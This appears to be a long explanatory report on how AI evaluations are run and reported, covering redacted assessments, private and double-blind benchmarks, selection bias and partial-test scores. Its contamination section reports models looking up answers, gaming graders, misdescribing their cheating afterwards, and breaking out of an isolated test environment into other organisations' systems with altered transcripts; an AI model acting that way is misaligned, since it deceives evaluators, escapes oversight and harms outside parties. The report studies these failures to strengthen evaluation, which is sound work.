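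The redactions limited what readers could check far more than they limited what METR could conclude. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be true, but nobody can confirm it without seeing the evidence. If a company redacts more of the evidence on one side of a question than on the other, the public part will be misleading even if every sentence in it is correct.

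Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its rights to suppress criticism, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence.

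The arrangement still doesn't meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. The open letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's stated reason may fit under intellectual property, but a right to redact anything non-public is much broader than that list.

An accountant can audit a company's books privately because everyone agrees on how to keep books. There are no such settled methods for measuring whether people might lose control of AI, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop them while the field depends on opaque judgment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, before the assessment came out.

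### What a report has to disclose

Several AI companies have now promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful. An evaluator may have access to a company's offices and every system, but readers learn little unless it reports which specific claim it tested, how it tested it, and what it found.

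*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting evaluation results, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, though most of its requirements would suit any capability test. A report should give the exact model version, the number of questions, the grading method, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also compare the model's performance with people's, or explain why that isn't possible.

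Other requirements concern how the developer reached its conclusion. The report should state which results would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone registered those criteria in advance. It should also describe any notable disagreements and disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release, since they often work under intense time pressure.

If OpenAI had met these requirements when it announced o3's FrontierMath score, readers would have known the model version, the harness and how the score changed under other conditions, and most of the argument in April would have been unnecessary.

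The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a careful account of a poor test can fully meet it. Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, calls for openness by default, with enough detail for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. The METR assessment could not meet the Canadian guidance because the people with the most informative evidence could not share it with a second evaluator.

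### Government institutes and private evaluators

Government institutes do not need the companies' money or donations, and they are a natural place to send details too sensitive to publish. They can also agree on common methods. NAAIMES, the international network that gives evaluators guidance on running and reporting tests, began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since refocused on the science of measurement. UK AISI expects shared practices to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

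Public money doesn't guarantee access. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 recalls that it needed teams inside the leading companies but lacked the funding and access to place them there. The consortium it built with more than 200 organisations did succeed in spreading common practices across the industry. A government may also have reasons to soften a finding, for example if it wants the company to invest in the country or uses the company's models.

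Private evaluators can specialise and may find it easier to disagree in public, as METR did in May. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports separately from the developers whose models it assessed. It asks to test a version as close as possible to the one that will go on sale, with the same tools and safeguards, which would prevent the confusion over versions that followed o3's release. But private groups usually get early access only if the developer chooses to give it.

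Either kind of evaluator also has to get its questions to the model. The first time anyone runs a private test, its questions reach the developer's servers, unless the developer hands over the model or both sides use confidential computing, which is meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner.

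## Can a test stay secret while it is being used?

A private test may no longer be private once it has passed through a developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a developer's server can log every question, whereas students who take a school exam remember little of it and rarely spread it widely.

The first score is usually safe, because the developer finished the model before the questions arrived. Later scores are at risk because the developer might train its next model on the logged questions, either deliberately or because an engineer collected old traffic for training without knowing that it contained a test. Evaluators can keep the answer key to themselves, but the developer could hire people to answer the questions.

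The evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Few developers will, because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. They say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the semi-private part of the ARC-AGI benchmark but never on the fully private part.

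### Promises, single-use questions and fresh questions

The usual way to keep a test secret is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the evaluator's questions or train on them. This is cheap and works for any kind of test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work at Google, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such arrangements have long kept outside prompts confidential. However, an evaluator has no good way to check whether a developer has kept its promise.

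An evaluator can avoid relying on a promise by using each question only once. First Proof does this by collecting new mathematics problems for every batch. Besides the work of writing questions, the main drawback is that models tested at different times take different tests. Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 70%. If they answer separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 points. If they answer the same 500, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.05 points. Matching that precision with separate sets would take 1,000 questions per model, or 2,000 in total instead of 500. The second set might also be harder, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet.

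Software can reduce the work of writing new questions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) generates them automatically from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. The test has to supply the new facts or let the model look them up, so this method suits tests of reading better than tests of programming. Even if no question is repeated, developers can still learn the general pattern from logged questions and train on it.

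Confidential computing tries to remove the exposure itself. Both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of a proprietary model in which neither side saw the other's secrets. The company supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

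Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the hash of the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and its own code. Both use encrypted connections.
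4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out sections that contain trade secrets, and a program then checks that those sections use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the prompts through the model.
6. The enclave releases the results to whichever party the two agreed on.

In the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the prompts or responses in either test, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five questions from a biology dataset.

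The chip creates the signature in step 2 with a key that it derives from secret numbers burned in by the manufacturer. The signature shows that a genuine chip is running exactly the software that produced the hash. The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so anyone inspecting it from outside sees only scrambled data. But the signature can't show that the software is harmless. If the approved program copied every prompt to an outside server, the signature would still be valid.

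The evaluator therefore has to either inspect the software or trust it. It also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is secret, and assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against it. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, so neither AVERI nor the program in step 4 could check all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the hash matched. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all these gaps and plan to work on them. The pilot made a leak much harder, but the evaluators still had to place considerable trust in Google.

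They also had to trust that the weights in the enclave were the ones customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may be tempted to swap versions between a test and the public release. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID that doesn't reveal how the version works.

Large agent tests would raise further problems for this method. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, but the largest models need many machines, and the protected system would have to include all of them. Trask and colleagues leave that for future work. The pilot's prompts also needed only a written response, whereas an agent may work for hours, install software and use websites. Using websites sends data out, but the enclave protects the prompts by stopping data from leaving. Evaluators would have to either put the agent's entire working environment inside the enclave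 or open a connection and control everything that passes through it.

A capability test usually needs more experimentation than a safety test with fixed prompts. Both sides must approve any code before it runs, so an evaluator would need the developer's approval each time they wanted to fix a faulty harness or try a better one. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and that effort would probably grow with the complexity of the test.

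### Answers found during the test

Even if the questions never leak, a model may find the answers while it is taking the test. In December 2025, NIST published an account of models looking up answers or exploiting flaws in the grading. In one example, Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models searching the web for answers to public benchmarks. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

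Scale AI's *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports the 15% fall in accuracy only for the contaminated questions, which its conference version puts at about 3% of the questions on three benchmarks. Even if accuracy on those questions fell by 15 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only about 0.45 points (0.03 × 15). The effect can be larger on other tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that contamination inflated performance by up to 4% on six public benchmarks, which could easily change the order of closely matched models.

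NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also searched the logs of its own tests, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and people to confirm the successful ones. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a solution online, and o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found that o3 twice looked up how the real programmers fixed the problem, which added at most 0.4 points to its score. Models also sometimes satisfied an automatic grader without doing the intended task. CAISI says its search may have missed some cases.

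Models can also find the answers to private tests. A new question may be based on a real event whose outcome is online, or the testers may leave an answer in the test files by mistake, as CAISI once did. An agent with web access may also leak a private question by sending parts of it to a search engine.

Cutting off internet access prevents most of this, but not all of it. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the breach exposed an answer key, and that the testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. They argue that a benchmark's developers can never certify it as free of such contamination, because that depends on what each model did in each run. Whoever reports a score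 should therefore state what the model could access and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts.

CAISI also recommends reviewing transcripts, partly because they can reveal broken tools and faulty tasks as well as cheating. Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. But it didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and in the July incident investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Evaluators of very capable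 agents therefore also need monitoring that the agent can't access.

### What secrecy costs

OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, and anyone else could have done the same. If the tasks had been private, outsiders would have had to trust the owner's claim that the answers were right, and they couldn't have judged whether the tasks resembled the work they cared about. A secret test of "general reasoning" might consist mostly of programming puzzles without readers knowing. Outsiders also can't replicate a result without the questions.

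The owner of a private test may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that builds a benchmark and sells services to the developers it ranks could shape the test to suit its clients. They propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private but publishing its design, which explains what the test is meant to measure and gives evidence that it does so.

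Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications for the test and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's tests of face-recognition software also use secret images and published protocols. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use private questions too, but disclose only broad task categories.

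One argument for secrecy comes from economics. A developer that knows a ranking gives most weight to mathematics can neglect everything else, but one that doesn't know the weights has to spread its effort. The economic result behind this argument assumes that the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the tester about its own strengths.

If the scoring rules are hidden, though, a reader can't interpret a score of 70% or rule out that the tester changed the rules after seeing the results. Testers can usually publish the scoring method without revealing any questions. If they want to keep the scoring weights secret until the test is over, they can publish a hash of them beforehand.

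A public design also doesn't help outsiders find wrong answers. The test's owner can let an independent auditor read everything, or publish a random sample of the questions once all the models have taken the test. If outside experts check 50 random questions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate in the whole test is below about 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would be error-free less than 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The owner then only has to replace those 50 questions.

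### How long a private test stays useful

Keeping a test private might be expected to make it last longer, but the best evidence so far doesn't show this. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish the best models. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by its standard error to get R. The saturation index is

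S = exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the top scores are bunched together and close to 0 when they are well separated. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (at least 0.7). Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

Only 4 of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a large difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The study found no evidence that privacy helps, but it doesn't rule that out.

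The number of saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating. On MATH-500, where the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, this treats 500 questions as about 22 and gives an index of 0.92, while the ordinary formula would give about 0.14. When they tried the ordinary formula on all the benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same saturation category.

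Benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the saturation index, because a longer test has a smaller standard error. In the raw data, saturation rose modestly with age, from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Regular updates didn't always prevent saturation. LiveBench, which adds new questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%.

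Saturation is a different problem from inflated scores. Suppose the five best models all score 97% on a private test because they can do the tasks. The test is saturated, but the scores are accurate. Suppose instead that five equally good models score 60%, 68%, 75%, 83% and 91% on a public test because their training data contained different numbers of the answers. This test looks unsaturated, but the differences between the scores don't reflect differences in ability. So even if private tests saturate as quickly as public ones, their scores may be much more trustworthy until then.

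Owners of private tests should therefore plan to replace them, and can publish the old questions when they do. Outsiders could then check the answers and rerun any models still available, though later models' scores on those questions would not count as held-out.

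## How does the choice of tasks, models and people shape the result?

Even a private, preregistered and independent test will give a biased score if the selection of tasks, models or participants depends on the likely result. Someone decides which tasks to keep, companies decide which models to enter, and people decide whether to take part.

### Questions that a model has already failed

Benchmark builders often write more questions than they need, try them on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. This practice, called adversarial filtering, is an easy way to make a test hard enough to distinguish future models, but it is unfair to the models used for the filtering.

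Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A benchmark builder keeps only the 400 questions that A got wrong. A scores 0% on those questions, while B gets about 240 right, or 60%. B leads by about 60 points on the resulting benchmark, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

In practice, models tend to fail the same questions. If the correlation between their results is ρ, B's expected score on the 400 questions is 60% × (1 − ρ), or 30% when ρ is 0.5. B still looks better than A, but its score now understates its ability.

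If A took the 400 questions again, it would probably score above zero, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If A had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its earlier failures were pure luck and it would score about 60% on the second run. If it always fails these questions, it would score 0% again.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. As a filter, contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and these went on to expert reviewers. The team tested eight models on the finished exam, and their scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the text questions.

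Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are "partially by design". They add that models scored above zero partly because they sometimes guess right on a second try, and that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. But their main results table mixes models used to filter the questions with models tested only afterwards, so its ranking isn't a fair comparison. This problem doesn't affect later models, since none of them were used to filter the questions. Still, a later model that scores 50% has answered half of the questions that earlier models got wrong, which is different from answering half of all hard academic questions.

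Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a milder filter to easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team tried each initial question four times on each of five models and kept it if any attempt failed. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time would pass this filter 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), if the attempts are independent. The team then wrote variants of each question, filtered those with seven models, and ended up with 136 groups of four.

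Kelly and colleagues handled the comparison between models better. None of the 18 models in their main ranking was on the panels that filtered the questions, and 16 came out after the data collection ended. The separation wasn't complete, because the team used answers from models it evaluated when it checked for faulty questions and chose which variant to drop from each group. The team lists scores for older models, including five of the seven filter models, separately for reference. It also states that the questions expose models' blind spots and don't represent everyday use. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the same five passed an average of 86% of groups. These results show that leading models still get some easy questions wrong, but they don't show how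 often an ordinary user will see such errors.

The choice of filter models may also have affected the ranking. Six of the seven came from Google and Anthropic, and one came from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam will be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place. They may simply be better, but using the same number of filter models from each company would have reduced the doubt about whether the filter helped them.

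The team also selected questions by human performance. Four people tried each initial question, and the team dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. People's accuracy was 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that passed this check and later ones. Because of the selection rule, the second figure could not have been below 75%, and a new group of people would probably score lower than 90.8%. Kelly and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing people with models by using people's results on all 315 questions and comparing only which categories are hardest for each.

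### Tasks that a computer can mark

Both exams also leave out work that is hard to mark automatically. Humanity's Last Exam prohibits open-ended questions, and Humanity's First Exam excludes image generation. In programming, a computer can check whether code passes tests much more easily than whether a colleague could maintain it.

This kind of selection tends to raise scores. A METR researcher who helped develop the time-horizon measure points out that developers can and do train models extensively on anything a computer can mark. This makes it hard to write computer-marked tasks that don't overstate how well models do at real work. The same researcher says METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two, which tends to lower scores. The two biases have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

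### Which models reach the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties.

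The platform lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and it publishes ratings only for the models they release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. The conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

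A developer that picks its highest-rated variant benefits both from real differences in how much voters like the variants and from lucky votes. Luck raises the top rating in the same way that it raises the best score among ten configurations. In Singh and colleagues' own tests, a rating had a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 20 points on average.

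Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second only about 27. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because the standard error is about 6 points with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, and the best of 50 equal variants would be overrated by about 14.

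The researchers also entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise, but a developer that can publish the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real voter preference.

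LMArena argues that helping developers to find their best model is good, and that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in. This answers the concern about luck better than the concern about what voters' preferences measure. The Llama 4 entry was a special version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, so extra votes for it would not have shown how good the downloadable version was. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that it was adding the downloadable version.

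LMArena (2025) has since introduced a "provisional" label, in May 2025, for cases where more than 10 variants had been in private testing at once. The label stays until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform added a "preliminary" label for every released model that it had first tested anonymously. If the early votes stay in the rating, fresh votes reduce the boost from early luck but don't remove it. A model with 3,000 early votes would still keep 60% of that boost after 2,000 fresh votes.

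Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Arena has not adopted it. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately, so readers can't see how many variants a developer tried or how the unpublished ones scored.

The mix of votes also affects ratings. In May 2026, the platform began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that these contests involve longer and harder prompts, with more programming. Voters also favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena adjusted its calculation for both biases, but the change in prompts could still move a model's rating without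 any change in the model. A buyer who wants help with code might prefer the new mix to the old one, which might better suit someone who wants short everyday answers.

### Which people and tasks enter a study

People can decide whether to join a study because of the effect it is meant to measure. METR ran into this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up programmers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

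Random assignment stops developers from using AI only on the easiest tasks, but it can't correct for tasks they never submit. This became a serious problem in METR's second study, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. When surveyed, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

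METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have saved the most time, so the second study is likely to understate the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI helps with most, the study will find a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back all 40, the study will find a saving of only 10%, and randomising the remaining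 tasks will not correct this.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had submitted and then had to complete without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again make AI look less useful.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. This is reasonable, but some of the study's other problems may not make the estimates too low. Some developers chose different kinds of task because they had AI agents, so the time saved may overstate the value of the help. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record.

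The difference between the two studies is therefore a poor measure of how much AI improved during 2025. Only 10 of the 16 original developers came back, for a third of the pay, and each could choose which tasks to submit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". Both intervals from the second study include zero effect, so this conclusion depends heavily on METR's judgment about the direction of the bias. METR's interviews with developers support it, but developers in the first study believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

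### How to get a better sample

The most useful remedy is to define the population of tasks before choosing any. A team testing programming ability might use every bug report closed during 2026 in 200 listed projects, draw tasks at random from these, and report how many it had to discard and why. Without a defined population, nobody can judge whether the tasks are typical. The METR researcher acknowledges that the population behind the time-horizon tasks is not very well defined, which makes it harder to extrapolate the trend.

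A random sample may contain many tasks that every model can do, which wastes money. The team can include more hard tasks without biasing the score if it also keeps some easy ones and gives them more weight. In the example with models A and B, the builder could keep all 400 questions that A failed, draw 60 at random from the 600 it passed, and count each of those 60 ten times.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
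| Correct on the 400 that A failed | 0 | 240 |
| Correct on the 60 drawn from the rest | 60 | 36 |
| Weighted total out of 1,000 | 0 + 600 = 600 | 240 + 360 = 600 |
| Score | 60% | 60% |

The builder now needs only 460 questions and, on average, gets the right score for both models. B's score is less precise than it would be on all 1,000 because each of the 60 easy questions has so much influence, but the builder could draw more easy questions if that precision matters.

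Benchmark builders who want only hard questions should filter with models that they won't compare afterwards, as Humanity's First Exam largely did. It would also help to choose the same number of filter models from each developer, and to report results for any filter model separately. The score still won't be representative of ordinary tasks, so the description of the benchmark should include the filter.

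For models and results, the remedy is a register of all runs. A leaderboard could list every variant that a developer tests, with its date and score, and hide the name until release if the developer wants to protect an unannounced product. Singh and colleagues also suggest limiting how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Even publishing just the number of variants would help readers. If they knew that a developer had tried 27 variants of similar quality, each rated with a standard error of 10 points, they could subtract about 20 points from the winner's early rating. That would be too much if the variants differed in quality, because some of the winner's lead would then be real.

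Studies of people are harder to fix because researchers can't force anyone to take part. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while. It could also give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody could withhold any, but these might not resemble the developers' own work. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias among developers, since half would have to give up AI completely.

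In any study design, researchers can record how many people they invited, how many refused and why. They could also ask participants to list the tasks they held back and estimate how long each would take with and without AI. Those estimates may be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first study, but the answers would still show what kinds of work are missing and how much.

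## What happens when a score covers only part of a test?

People who use a benchmark can leave out some of its tasks. A score is the number of tasks solved divided by the number counted, so leaving out tasks the model failed raises the score. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If its developer drops 25 of the tasks it failed, the score rises to 350/475, or 73.7%, even though the model has done no better.

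There are good reasons to leave tasks out. A task may be broken, so that even the official solution fails. A model that reads only text can't answer a question about a photograph. Running every task can also be expensive. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5, or about $645 for all 500 tasks, so a researcher comparing twenty versions of a harness may prefer a sample of 50. None of these reasons depends on how well the model did, but omissions become a problem when someone chooses them after seeing the results.

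### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released models within two days of each other and reported almost the same score on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports 74.5% on all 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9%, an apparent lead of 0.4 points, but on only 477 tasks. According to a footnote, OpenAI left out the other 23 because they could not run on its systems.

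A reader can find out how much the other 23 might matter by counting them first as failures and then as successes. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 tasks, or about 357.3. (This isn't a whole number, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.) Its score on the full test would therefore be between

357.3/500 ≈ 71.5% and (357.3 + 23)/500 ≈ 76.1%

Claude's 74.5% falls inside that range, so the published figures don't show which model would have scored higher on all the tasks. GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 omitted tasks, or 66%, to match Claude's score. It would have stayed ahead if those tasks were about as hard as the rest, but fallen behind if they were much harder.

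The same method works for any test. If a model scores p on a test of n tasks with m of them left out, its full score is at least p(n − m)/n and at most m/n above that minimum. Economists call these worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the missing results and so give the widest range that fits the data, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. Running GPT-5 on the 477 tasks again would not narrow the range.

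The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and abandoned them because the results were so conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) treats them as a starting point that researchers can narrow by adding assumptions. For example, if we assume GPT-5 would have solved between 50% and 90% of the 23 tasks, its full score would be between 73.8% and 75.6%. That range is much narrower, but it still includes Claude's score.

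The omitted tasks were not a random sample. OpenAI left out 7 of the 34 tasks from the charting library matplotlib and 3 of the 10 from the code checker pylint, but only 2 of the 231 from the web framework Django, according to its list and Willison's count of tasks per project. Tasks like these may still be about as hard as the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar problem with 16 tasks that didn't run reliably on Epoch's systems. On another group's leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% with those tasks and would have scored 59.8% without them, which implies that it solved about 10 of the 16. But Epoch's 16 tasks may not overlap with OpenAI's 23.

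OpenAI almost certainly didn't choose the 23 omitted tasks to flatter GPT-5. Anthropic's announcement, published two days before GPT-5 came out, already said that OpenAI reported its scores on a 477-task subset. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed subset of the same size. GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier models were therefore scored on the same number of tasks, and only the comparison with other companies' models was off. Once OpenAI had named the 23 tasks, Anthropic could have fixed that comparison without a new run by publishing Claude's score on the other 477.

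A 0.4-point lead would not have been meaningful even if both scores had used the same denominator. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. The harness also probably mattered more than the missing tasks. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 71.8% on all 500 tasks with the OpenHands harness. With the minimal harness used by Vals AI, it scored 69.0% on the same tasks.

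Newer models have long since overtaken both. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of the 500 tasks, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because it was saturated. That July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI named no successor but called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers.

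### One test, many denominators

OpenAI's 477 was only one of several versions of the test in use. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, used 459 tasks.

| Who reported the score | Tasks counted | Reason | Width of worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from Claude 4 on | 500 | – | 0 points |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Some tasks did not run | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | 484 | Some tasks did not run reliably | 3.2 |
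| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | Some tasks did not run | 4.6 |
| *ORACLE-SWE* | 459 | "After filtering" | 8.2 |

For a sample of 50 tasks, the worst-case bounds would be 90 points wide, which is too wide to be useful. But if someone draws the 50 at random, the omitted tasks differ from the sampled ones only by chance, and the ordinary standard error applies. For a model that solves 75% of tasks, it is about 6 points. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large improvement in a harness, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

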